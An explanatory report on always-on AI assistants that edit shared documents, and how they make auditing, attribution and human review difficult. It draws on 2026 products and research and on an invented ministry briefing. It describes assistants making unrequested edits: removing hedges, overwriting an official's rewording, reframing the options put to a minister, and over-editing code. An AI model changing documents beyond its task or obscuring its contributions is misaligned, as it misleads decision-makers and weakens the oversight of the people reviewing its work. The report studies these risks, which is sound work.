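# AI assistants that draft and analyse in the background: auditing, attribution and human review

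## What a background assistant does, from first trigger to filed document

A background assistant is an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) that keeps working between a person's requests. A schedule or an event starts it, and it has standing access to that person's files, messages or applications. Several large technology companies released such assistants during 2026, some only as previews or to selected customers. They sort mail, prepare meeting papers and revise drafts while their users do something else.

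The same products create a record-keeping problem. When an assistant edits a document many times a week alongside human editors, the finished text may not show who wrote what, or on what basis. That makes the work harder to audit and attribute, and harder for a person to review properly before anyone relies on it.

### How it differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers when someone types. Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026) says that older assistants need an open browser window or a running application to finish a task. Early agents could take many steps in a row, but someone still had to start them. In a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that users initiated every agent task at that point, and that agents should in future do things for people without being asked.

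A background assistant has a goal that lasts beyond any one conversation, so a person can tell it once to keep a report current or watch for unpaid invoices. It also keeps a memory between tasks and has connections to the person's accounts. For documents, the connections matter most, because they increasingly allow the assistant to write as well as read. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in July its Microsoft 365 connector became able to create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services, once an organisation's administrators allow it.

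The simplest trigger is a schedule. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for office work, in February 2026, and since July they can run with no device online. An event can also start the work. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT Work uses new messages from Teams and Slack to update documents or slides without being told to, then shares the important changes with the team.

Some products can start work based only on the software's own estimate that it could be useful. Claude Tag, a version of Anthropic's model that sits in a Slack channel, replies when someone mentions it and sometimes when nobody has. Anthropic reports in *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) that it now uses the wider channel, its memory and its standing instructions to decide when to reply, and has become roughly 30% better at doing so. This kind of trigger is harder to reconstruct than a scheduled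 one, because a combination of many messages may have set it off.

Mail filters and spreadsheet macros have also run unasked for decades, but they apply fixed rules that a person can look up. A background assistant interprets what it reads and composes new text, so knowing its instructions isn't enough to know what it wrote.

### The products of 2026

Microsoft (2026) announced Scout on 2 June as the first of its "Autopilots", always-on agents that act without a prompt each time and under their own identity. Scout works across Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint. Unprompted, it can coordinate meeting times, flag important meetings and prepare material for them, block out calendar time for upcoming deliverables, and point out stalled decisions. McCall (2026), in *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*, reports that it also drafts responses and chases open tasks while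 its user is away. Microsoft says sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off", which presumably leaves each organisation to decide which ones do. The June release was experimental, for a private preview group and organisations in the company's Frontier programme.

Google's equivalent is Gemini Spark, which users have to choose to turn on. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes it as an agent that manages tasks proactively under the user's direction. It runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) adds that it connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets with no setup. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), its schedules can monitor topics in news, finance and other fields, and since late June it has been able to read comments in Google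 Docs files. A colleague's comment can therefore become one of its inputs.

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that a dot with no task does "proactive research" through read-only connections, so it can gather material but cannot send or change anything. ASCII's *OpenAI、24時間働くAIエージェント「dots」発表* (2026) describes how a dot can go through what arrived overnight and report the important items in the morning. Users write rules for which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take.

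Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the most concrete account of a dot at work, a test by the journalist Casey Newton. His dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his calendar and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy. It also helped to complete an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. An assistant preparing an official paper for a ministry does a similar job, combining several sources into one document.

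Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October to subscribers in the United States who join a waiting list. Duet sends a briefing each morning and then checks the connected accounts every few hours. Anthropic chose this interval because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster, according to a company quote in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something, Duet shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. It cannot trade securities or make transfers between accounts, even with the user's approval. All other actions go through an automated check, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Rooprai's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* notes that Anthropic acknowledges Duet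 can misjudge urgency.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September as a consumer product for errands such as bookings and purchases. It too runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, and it asks before it sends an email or buys anything, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). Three weeks later, Meta extended it to small businesses, with connections to QuickBooks, Slack and Stripe.

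The approval rules for Duet and Muse both cover acts with consequences outside the user's own files, such as sending a message or making a payment. Neither list includes rewording a sentence in a shared draft. In Duet, such an edit would apparently fall to the automated check for risky actions, which seems unlikely to flag the removal of one cautious word. Microsoft enforces data protection rules when Scout writes something, but those rules concern sensitivity labels and data loss, so they would not catch a wrong word. A dot's owner could perhaps write a rule requiring approval for every edit, but this would remove much of the product's appeal.

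During the autumn Anthropic moved further away from requiring approval for each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in an update of 22 October, announced that from the following week an automated check would by default replace per-action approval for new sessions in most Claude apps on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says that in its testing of Claude Code, a programming tool, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. That is a reasonable argument for using the check on dangerous commands, but it does not extend to checking whether a paragraph is accurate.

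Duet seems to have stayed a preview, since Anthropic's *Articles* (2026) lists no wider release in posts up to 17 November. On 12 November, Anthropic added Claude Meetings, a beta that joins a video call as a visible participant, takes notes and builds documents while people talk.

The makers give similar reasons for using these assistants. Google promises to give people time back, and Microsoft says it wants to reduce the coordination work that builds up through the day. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced dots as a way to recover time and attention for work "at a higher level". OpenAI also cites a marketing executive at the software company Zapier who used ChatGPT Work to build a system for reviewing thousands of sales leads a month. The system traced customer contacts across several tools, found where follow-ups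 broke down and produced a weekly dashboard for executives, which reportedly revealed potential sales in seven figures.

Sellers chose these examples, so they call for some caution. Newton, who is more independent, was also impressed after limited testing. There is clearly demand too, since Muse reached the top of the American App Store's free chart ten days after its release. None of this shows how accurate the drafts are. The difficulty is tied to the benefit, because an assistant saves time mostly when its user does not have to look at each thing it does.

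### The chain of stages, in an invented example

In an invented example, a health ministry produces a weekly 60-sentence briefing on hospital waiting times. A background assistant has access to the hospitals' figures, the team's mail and the shared draft. It makes six passes a day from Monday to Friday. In each pass, it starts up, reads its sources and changes or adds to the document. Each pass changes four sentences, so by the end of the week the assistant has made 30 passes and 120 sentence changes, an average of two per sentence. If each pass picked its four sentences at random, only about eight of the 60 would be unchanged at the end of the week.

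Two officials also edit the draft by hand. On Friday, after the last pass, a senior official has 20 minutes to review the briefing before it goes to the minister.

At pass 17, the fifth on Wednesday, the assistant changes "may have fallen" to "have fallen" in a statement about waiting times. It makes another 13 passes and 52 more sentence changes before the senior official opens the document.

| Stage | What happens | In the ministry's week |
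|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A time, an event or the software's own estimate starts a pass | The clock, six times a day |
| Reading of sources | The assistant opens the files, messages and data it can reach | New hospital figures, emails, the current draft |
| Analysis | It selects, compares and interprets | It compares this month's waits with last month's |
| Draft | It writes or rewrites text | Four sentences change |
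| Repeated passes | Later passes start from the text that earlier ones left | 30 passes, with two officials editing in between |
| Handover | A person receives the draft to check it | The senior official, on Friday, for 20 minutes |
| Decision | Someone relies on the document | The minister decides whether to keep paying for extra clinics |
| Filed record | The organisation stores the document, with whatever it has kept alongside | The final briefing goes into the ministry's archive |

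The analysis and drafting stages produce decision support, meaning summaries, rankings, options, forecasts and recommendations prepared for someone who will decide. In the ministry's case, the minister may read sentences about a waiting-time table without ever seeing the table.

The first four stages of the chain repeat, running 30 times in the week, while handover, decision and filing each happen once. In each pass, the assistant reads the draft as earlier passes and the two officials left it. The draft it reads in pass 18 includes the words "have fallen" from pass 17, and in a later pass it could easily write a sentence about "the fall in waiting times" that treats the point as settled. An official could do the same on Thursday morning without having touched the original sentence.

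Nothing so far shows that the change at pass 17 was a mistake. The last hospitals may have sent in their figures on Wednesday, in which case the firmer wording is correct. Or the assistant may have dropped the caution by accident while tightening the prose. The filed briefing could read the same in both cases.

### Audit, attribution and human review

An audit reconstructs what was done, by whom, from which sources and in what order. Suppose that in March a parliamentary committee asks why the ministry said that waits had fallen. An auditor would need to find pass 17, establish what started it, and see the hospital figures as they stood on that Wednesday, since hospitals correct their returns and the March figures may differ. The auditor would also need the text before and after the pass, and the later passes in sequence, to find out what was built on the change. An audit therefore draws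 on every stage of the chain, and a gap at an early stage is difficult to fill from a later one, because the final document, for example, doesn't show what the assistant read and left out.

Attribution assigns a passage, a judgement or an action to the person or system it came from. Attributing a passage means linking its words to whoever last changed them and keeping that link through later passes. Judgements are harder to attribute. If the assistant wrote "have fallen" because an official's comment had asked for plainer language, a tag on the words would record that the assistant wrote them but not that the official prompted the change. Attribution therefore needs records from the drafting stage and the repeated passes above all, but also from the reading stage, where the assistant took in the comment. The record of the decision stage must show who adopted the briefing as the ministry's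 own.

Human review is a check of AI work, before anyone relies on it, by a person who can change or reject it. An official who may only acknowledge receipt of the briefing has not reviewed it. Review takes place at the handover, so the reviewer can use only material that has reached her by then and that she has time to open. To judge the sentence from pass 17, she needs the hospital figures, and it would help her a good deal to know that the wording was more cautious until Wednesday. She also needs to be inclined to doubt the sentence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, makes that less likely.

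An organisation can do well at one of the three and fail at the others, although one good record would serve them all to some degree. If the senior official notices on Friday that four hospitals have yet to report, and puts "may" back, the review has succeeded even if she never learns whether the assistant or a colleague took the word out. The ministry might keep a flawless record of all 30 passes that nobody opens until the committee writes in March, long after the minister has closed the clinics. And a mark showing that the assistant wrote the sentence would be accurate whether or not waiting times had fallen.

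## How human and AI writing become inseparable in one draft

By Friday afternoon, neither the text of the ministry's briefing nor its ordinary version history shows which parts came from the officials and which from the assistant. This information is lost in small steps over the week, without anyone having to hide it. Most of these steps are office habits that did little harm when every editor was a person whom a colleague could ask.

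### What a version history records

An assistant that works through an official's login saves its edits under her name. If it saves 30 edits to a briefing, the version history lists 30 extra saves by her, some made while she was in meetings, and none by the assistant. An auditor would have to guess from the timing which saves were automatic. Microsoft, however, gives Scout its own identity, so Scout's edits could at least carry a separate name.

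Even when the assistant has a separate identity, a version history can misattribute text, because it records who saved a change, not who composed it. If an official asks a chatbot for a paragraph in another window and pastes the answer into the briefing, the history lists her as the paragraph's author. If she writes a paragraph in an email to the team, and the assistant, which reads the team's mail, copies it into the draft, the history credits the assistant.

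Version histories tend to store snapshots, and one snapshot can cover several minutes of editing. If an official has a briefing open while the assistant is editing it in the background, the same saved version may contain both her changes and the assistant's. Comparing it with the previous version shows which words differ, but not in what order they changed or why.

The way an assistant edits can affect how easily its changes can be told apart from the human's text. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 systems and 29 benchmarks, distinguishes edits to a single unit, such as a passage, from edits that regenerate the whole document. If the assistant regenerates all 60 sentences of a draft to change four, a comparison of the two versions will still show which four changed, provided that the other 56 come back word for word.

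Research on code suggests that AI assistants may change more of a draft than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) documents repairs that pass their tests but change far more of the program than the fault required. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the rest of the code reduced this over-editing, and it also made the repairs correct more often in the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). A ministry could include the same instruction in its assistant's standing instructions, though a briefing has no test suite to check whether any remaining unnecessary changes did harm.

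Some developers restrict how the model can edit a draft. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for AI-drafted manuscripts that has the model patch numbered lines instead of rewriting a section. In one trial, Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus produced a valid patch in 75% of 192 cases. All the failures came from two of the eight kinds of fault the researchers planted, apparently because the model submitted an empty edit to delete the faulty line. An edit history made of such patches would be much easier to read than one made of rewritten sections.

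Even a complete history takes work to search. Suppose the ministry's software shows who last changed each sentence. If the assistant picks sentences at random, there is a (56/60)^13, or about 41%, chance that none of the 13 passes after pass 17 changes the same sentence again. In the other 59% of cases, the software would show a later pass, and somebody would have to go back through the versions to find where "may" disappeared.

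### Copying, accepting and rewording

Official documents seldom stay in the file where they were drafted. If an official pastes a 60-sentence briefing into the ministry's template, or into an email for the minister's office, on a Friday afternoon, the text and perhaps the formatting carry over, but the version history stays in the old file. The new file's history begins with that official adding all 60 sentences at once, so an auditor who has only the archived copy will see one author.

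Programmers faced this problem earlier. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) cites research on code repositories which found that people frequently treated copied snippets as their own work.

AI assistants can also mistake a user's remarks for part of a pasted document when nothing clearly separates the two. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) found that models sometimes carried such remarks into the edited document. For example, an official's note to "check this with the regional office" could end up in the briefing. Explicit boundary markers significantly reduced the problem in 19 of 20 models. Adding an instruction to leave the remarks out eliminated every detected case in ten models, but with that instruction, 16 of the 50 Python outputs from Anthropic's Opus were invalid code, compared with none when only the markers were used.

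Word processors can keep contributions apart temporarily by tracking changes. Each insertion and deletion appears in colour with an editor's name until someone accepts or rejects it. The feature is meant to help people agree on a text, so the colour disappears once they have agreed. By Friday the assistant will have marked up most of the briefing's sentences, making the page tiring to read, and one click on "Accept all changes" will produce a clean copy. The coloured version may survive as an earlier snapshot, if the software saved one and the ministry archives more than the final file.

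Rewording does the most lasting damage because it can hide who wrote what even when nobody has stripped or cleaned the record. Suppose that pass 17 turned "Waiting times may have fallen in most regions" into "Waiting times have fallen in most regions". On Thursday morning an official who finds this flat rewrites it as "Most regions have seen shorter waits". At pass 22 that afternoon the assistant, instructed to keep terms consistent, restores "Waiting times have fallen in most regions". A comparison of Wednesday's last version with Friday's shows no difference in the sentence, although the official rewrote it in between and the assistant reversed her change.

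The assistant might instead have kept some of her wording and written "Most regions have seen waiting times fall". The first four words are hers and the last three are the assistant's. Software that tracked every character could colour the words by author, but it would be hard to name an author for the whole sentence. Zindulka's team similarly observes that writing tools in general put suggestions straight into the working document, that users accept or overwrite them keystroke by keystroke, and that the finished text looks uniform.

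### Where the words came from and where the claim came from

The official wrote Thursday's sentence, "Most regions have seen shorter waits", herself. But the definite claim that waits got shorter entered the briefing at pass 17, when the assistant removed "may". A record of who typed what would attribute the sentence to the official, so if the claim is false, an inquiry that relied on the record would start with her instead of the assistant.

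Conversely, if an official's email prompted the change, the assistant supplied the wording for her claim. The claim might also come from neither of them, if a hospital's covering note already said that waits were down and the assistant repeated it.

Claims can also spread through a draft without their original wording. If an official relies on the firmer sentence when she writes in the summary that the extra clinics appear to be working, her sentence depends on a three-letter deletion she never saw. The two sentences share no phrase, so comparing their wording won't reveal the connection. An auditor would need to know what she had read before she wrote. Even she may not be able to tell how much of her judgement came from the draft, since an assistant's text can shift its reader's opinions.

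Researchers have begun to measure these contributions separately. In the questionnaire used in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), for instance, writers report how much they and the AI each contributed to the core ideas, organisation and wording. The wording may matter most for credit or style. But a parliamentary committee that wants to know why the ministry announced a fall needs to trace the claim, which is harder to do than tracing the wording.

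### How much of the draft stays untouched

If each pass picks four of the 60 sentences at random, regardless of earlier changes, a given sentence has a 56/60 chance of being left alone in any one pass. The chance that it is left alone in all 30 is (56/60)^30, or about 13%, which accounts for the roughly eight unchanged sentences in the ministry's week. Of the remaining 52, about 16 change once, 17 twice and 19 three times or more.

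Real edits would hardly be random. New hospital figures affect the sentences that report figures, while the paragraph explaining how the ministry defines a waiting time may stay the same for months. Suppose that all 120 changes fall within the same 20 sentences. The other 40 stay untouched, so the untouched share rises from 13% to 67%. But the 20 sentences change six times each on average, and practically all of them change at least once. Clustering therefore leaves more of the document untouched but mixes human and AI writing more thoroughly in the rest, which probably contains the statements that the minister will act on.

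An assistant could also work through the briefing in order, changing four sentences in each pass. It would have changed every sentence by pass 15, the third pass on Wednesday.

The untouched share is a rough measure because it counts a moved comma and a deleted "may" as one change each. A sentence that the assistant left alone this week also may not have come from a person, because weekly briefings often start from the previous week's text. If this one does, and the random pattern holds for both weeks, the assistant will have left only about one of the 60 sentences unchanged in both.

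### What repeated editing does to the content

Blending human and AI writing would be less serious if every edit preserved the facts. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research tested whether language models can do this over a long series of edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation.

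The team used edits that have an exact reverse, because checking thousands of edited documents by hand would have been impractical. In one example, the model receives a non-profit organisation's ledger and splits it into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. The team chained ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and each trip started from the output of the one before, as the ministry's passes did.

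The test used 310 sets of real documents, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Each set also included related files that the task did not require, as a work folder would. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into parts and compares their meaning. In a recipe, reordering the ingredients does not affect the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it sharply.

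All 19 models tested, from six developers, lost content. The average loss after 20 interactions was half the document, and for the three best models it was about a quarter. The scores below give the percentage of content that survived, with the older GPT 4o for comparison.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
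| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Scores could fall sharply after a strong start. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, at 91.5 and 91.1, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1. A ministry that tests an assistant for only a morning could easily miss a weakness that appears after a few days.

In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved practically everything. Models did worse with ordinary language and with specialised formats, including earnings statements, which are probably closer than Python to a briefing on hospital figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached the researchers' 98% threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields.

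After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 had kept 91.4% of a 1,000-token document but only 59.9% of a 10,000-token one. A 60-sentence briefing might run to about 2,000 tokens, and at that length the score was 89.9%. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's main score from 71.5% to 77.8%. A background assistant with standing access to a whole team's mail has much more irrelevant material within reach. When the researchers extended the chain to 100 interactions, the losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60%.

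Four GPT models did the same tasks with tools for reading files, writing them and running code, and they lost another six percentage points on average, even though a model that can search and replace doesn't need to retype the whole document. GPT 5.4 lost three. The team built only a basic set of tools, so better ones might well reverse this.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional failures in which a model lost at least ten points in a single round trip. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's contained at least one such failure, so a fair number of documents came through with little harm while others lost a great deal. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors seem harder to notice than deletions because an altered figure leaves no gap in the text.

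A second model offers limited help in finding such errors. Laban and his co-authors asked GPT 5.4 to judge how closely edited documents matched the originals. On the harder cases, where the two documents were similar in length, its ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the detailed scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because those documents still looked much like the originals.

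These results may apply only partly to the ministry. The benchmark used severe edits, such as splitting a document up and reassembling it, and the researchers found that restructuring was significantly harder for models than local edits. No person checked the work between steps. The method works only with reversible edits, and it cannot show whether the original edit or its reversal caused a given error. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, and developers have released others since. The score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so newer models may do considerably better.

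Other limitations probably had the opposite effect, raising the score. In about one step in six, models carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the step easier to undo. The documents were also fairly short.

The three researchers returned to the subject in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), after the paper was widely discussed. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, and say that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of such a system. It appeared on 15 May, less than three weeks before Microsoft announced Scout. The company has an interest in the reassuring interpretation, although it also published the unfavourable results.

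Small losses add up quickly even under gentler assumptions. If a fact has a 0.995 probability of surviving each pass, its probability of surviving 30 passes is 0.995^30, or 0.86. If the briefing contained 40 facts, five or six of them would be wrong or missing by Friday. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final score in the benchmark is equivalent to an average of about 0.989 per interaction. Used loosely as a survival rate, that average would give each fact a 0.73 probability of surviving 30 passes.

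An assistant that changes only four of the briefing's 60 sentences in each pass rewrites a given sentence once every 15 passes on average. A 99.5% chance of preserving a fact in each pass therefore corresponds to a 7.5% chance of spoiling it each time the assistant rewrites its sentence. A careful assistant may do much better. An assistant that regenerates the whole briefing puts all 60 sentences at risk in every pass.

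The calculation also assumes that passes are independent and that errors are never corrected, and either assumption could be wrong. An assistant that rereads the hospitals' figures at every pass may correct an earlier error, which would raise the survival rate. If errors arrive in bursts, as they did in the benchmark, the same average would mean several sound briefings followed by one with many mistakes. By contrast, if errors were independent, a briefing with 40 facts would almost never reach Friday without a mistake.

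Checking a draft midway gives only temporary protection. As Wang and colleagues point out, a check can become out of date once someone revises the material it covered. If an official verified the sentence about waiting times on Tuesday, when it still contained "may", that check does not cover the later version without the word.

### Why asking the author does not settle it

When the files don't show who wrote what, an auditor might ask the officials which parts they wrote. Zindulka and colleagues ran a pre-registered experiment to test how well people can answer that question. The participants were 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week.

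Each participant produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and later wrote one sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in alternation, so that every participant produced all four combinations of human and AI work. When using the chatbot, they had to paste its text and could edit it only by deleting. About a week later they saw their own 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the wording had each come from themselves or from work with the AI.

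| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had put an AI's idea into their own words correctly identified its source less often than the 50% expected by chance, because most of them remembered the idea as their own. An official who rewords an assistant's sentence is in the same position. She may well remember correctly that she wrote the words but be wrong about where the claim came from.

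Participants who had reworded an AI idea rated their certainty about its origin at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were about equally sure whether they were right or wrong. Across the whole task, they overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for wording. An auditor could not tell reliable answers from unreliable ones by asking the officials how certain they were.

The experiment is a limited guide to office work. The texts were single sentences on assigned topics, produced in one session, and participants had less reason to remember them than an official has to remember a briefing for a minister. In the second session, participants saw the sentences without the original ideas, which probably made it harder to recall where an idea came from. They also could not consult their chat histories, as people at work often can, although a chat history covers only what the person asked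 for.

The test was also easier than the ministry's situation because participants watched the chatbot's text arrive and pasted it in themselves. Nobody in the ministry was present at pass 17, so the officials have no memory of it. At best they remember the draft as it stood when they last read it, and each might reasonably suppose that an unfamiliar sentence came from the other. Zindulka and colleagues expect memory to be worse where an AI makes decisions on its own, but they did not test this. Unless the assistant kept a record of the pass, it could offer only a plausible reconstruction of what it did.

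People who remember which text an AI wrote may still not disclose it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reported two earlier studies, with 30 and 96 participants, of texts that an AI had written for people in a personalised style. The participants did not consider themselves the text's owners or authors, yet they did not publicly declare the AI as its author. The more they had influenced a text, the more they felt it was theirs. The studies were small and used the tools of their time. Choosing not to declare an AI's authorship is a different problem from forgetting it, but both would lead to the same incomplete answer on a disclosure form.

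Work published in 2026 has focused more on how writers feel about such text than on what they remember of it. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) examines how an assistant's persona, and its imitation of a writer's style from a short sample, affect the writer's sense of owning the text. *AI Personalization Paradox* concludes that personalised AI undermines autonomy and ownership in writing. A feeling of ownership is poor evidence of authorship, because an official may feel detached from a paragraph she wrote under pressure or attached to one she only approved.

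Personalisation may also remove one of the few clues people have. In the memory experiment, 58% of participants said that features of the writing, such as its tone or its British or American spelling, could help them decide where a text came from. An assistant that has learned the team's style from years of its briefings would leave fewer such clues. Software can sometimes recognise an individual's style, but *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for 44% of Reddit texts by writers whose names it rated as familiar and only 4% of those by other writers. Most ministry officials presumably belong to the second group.

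## How background analysis shapes a decision before anyone reviews it

Before the assistant writes any of the ministry's briefing, it chooses which files to open and picks out what seems to matter. Those choices affect which facts reach the minister, what question the briefing addresses and which options it lists. Much of this influence leaves no text to tag, so the ministry would miss some of it even if it could identify the author of every word.

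### Sources, questions and options

Suppose the assistant goes through 300 emails and hospital returns during the week and uses 15 of them. An auditor could in principle trace those 15 from the text of the briefing, but not the other 285. One of the unused items might be a note from a large hospital explaining that it has moved 400 patients to a different list, which makes its waits look shorter than they are. A junior official could also leave out that note, and ministers have always depended on other people's selections. But a colleague can ask the official what she read, and she would probably remember a note she had decided not to use.

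Summaries involve the same kind of selection on a smaller scale. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examines four language models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. In about 22% of cases, the summary's tone differed from the source's, for example by being neutral where the interview was negative. About 6% of the summaries matched the opening third of the source markedly better than the middle third. The models were small or already old in 2025, and the team measured the summaries but did not measure anyone's decisions. Summarising each third of a document separately, with an equal share of the length, was one of the team's more successful remedies.

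The assistant can also affect how the minister sees the decision. On Thursday, in pass 20, it rewrites the last four sentences of the briefing: one that states the question for the minister and three that set out options. Its rewrite could depend on the wording earlier in the briefing.

| | If the draft has "may have fallen" | If the draft has "have fallen" |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do we know enough to decide about the extra clinics? | Are the extra clinics still needed? |
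| Option 1 | Keep paying for them | Keep paying for them |
| Option 2 | Close them | Close them now |
| Option 3 | Pay for one more month, until the last hospitals report | Close them in stages |

The second version omits the option of waiting because the text no longer mentions anything to wait for. On Friday the senior official will see three reasonable options. She can strike out a bad one, but she has to think of the missing one herself. If she notices the firm claim earlier in the text and puts "may" back, she corrects only that sentence. The question and options that pass 20 based on it stay the same.

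The way the assistant words the question also affects the decision. When it asks "Are the extra clinics still needed?", a fall in waiting times becomes a reason to close them. If it had asked "Are the extra clinics working?", the same fall would be a reason to keep them. Both questions are fair and neither contains a false statement, so checking the facts in the briefing would not reveal the problem.

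### How cautious wording disappears

The edit at pass 17 is common. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* whether language models preserve a claim's certainty when asked only to reword it. They gave five models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its reworded version, both unlabelled, and judged which expressed more certainty. On 240 pairs that 129 people also rated, its judgements correlated better with the group's average than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). The raters disagreed a good deal, so outperforming a typical rater is a fairly modest standard.

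When the models paraphrased scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the new sentences were more certain or less certain than the originals, compared with 24% to 38% for radiology. Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. They made 25% to 30% of uncertain radiology sentences firmer. If the assistant strengthened cautious sentences at a similar rate, rewriting ten of them once in the ministry's briefing would leave two or three too firm.

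The researchers also had each model reword its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. With radiology sentences, the change kept accumulating, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. The radiology sentences had about three times as many cautious expressions per 100 words as the scientific findings, so perhaps there was more caution to remove. A briefing full of provisional hospital figures might be similar.

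Telling the model to preserve certainty, combined with two other instructions, brought strengthening and weakening roughly into balance, but the certainty of about 40% of the rewritten scientific sentences still changed. Larger models were not consistently better. When models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, although the team has not yet fully validated that measurement against human judgement.

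*SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "possibly" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This is consistent with AI editing removing caution, but the finding covers only one field and does not show that AI caused the change.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found no significant overgeneralisation in summaries by Claude models. But a summary can keep the scope of a finding and still drop its "may". In later tests by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened claims from academic abstracts 11 times as often as it weakened them. Models can also make people's positions vaguer. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote about whether money buys happiness, and the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily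 on a model than among those who wrote without one. An assistant could therefore make a factual claim too firm and a recommendation too weak in the same briefing.

### When summaries become sources

On Wednesday evening, one of the officials copies "Waiting times have fallen in most regions" into an email to the regional offices. On Thursday, one office repeats the claim in its own report, in slightly different words. In pass 23, the assistant opens that report and adds to the briefing that "regional offices also report shorter waits". The briefing now appears to have two sources for the fall in waiting times, but both come from pass 17.

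Re-entry happens when an AI-written summary goes into a file, a message or someone's memory and later comes back as a source. Suppose a senior official thinks it 60% likely that waiting times have fallen, and assumes that any one report is right 80% of the time. One report of a fall should raise her estimate to about 86%, and a second, independent report should raise it to 96%. If the second report only repeats the first, her estimate should stay at 86%. If she counts both anyway, she will put the chance that she is wrong at 4% when it should be about 14%.

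A claim can re-enter the analysis without involving a second office, either from the assistant's own memory or from the archive if next week's briefing starts from this week's. To check whether two documents really confirm each other, someone has to trace both back to the hospitals' figures.

The US Army's Command and General Staff College has tried a chain of agents that reuses AI summaries by design. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describe an exercise in mission analysis, an early stage of army planning in which a staff works out what its orders require. Fourteen students did the work with minimal AI support. Two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform:

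- The overall agent read the orders, army doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, assumptions and risks.
- The intelligence agent analysed the enemy and the terrain.
- The combined agent turned their outputs into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for evaluating courses of action.
- The brief agent made the slides. It had no access to the original documents and worked only from the other agents' products.

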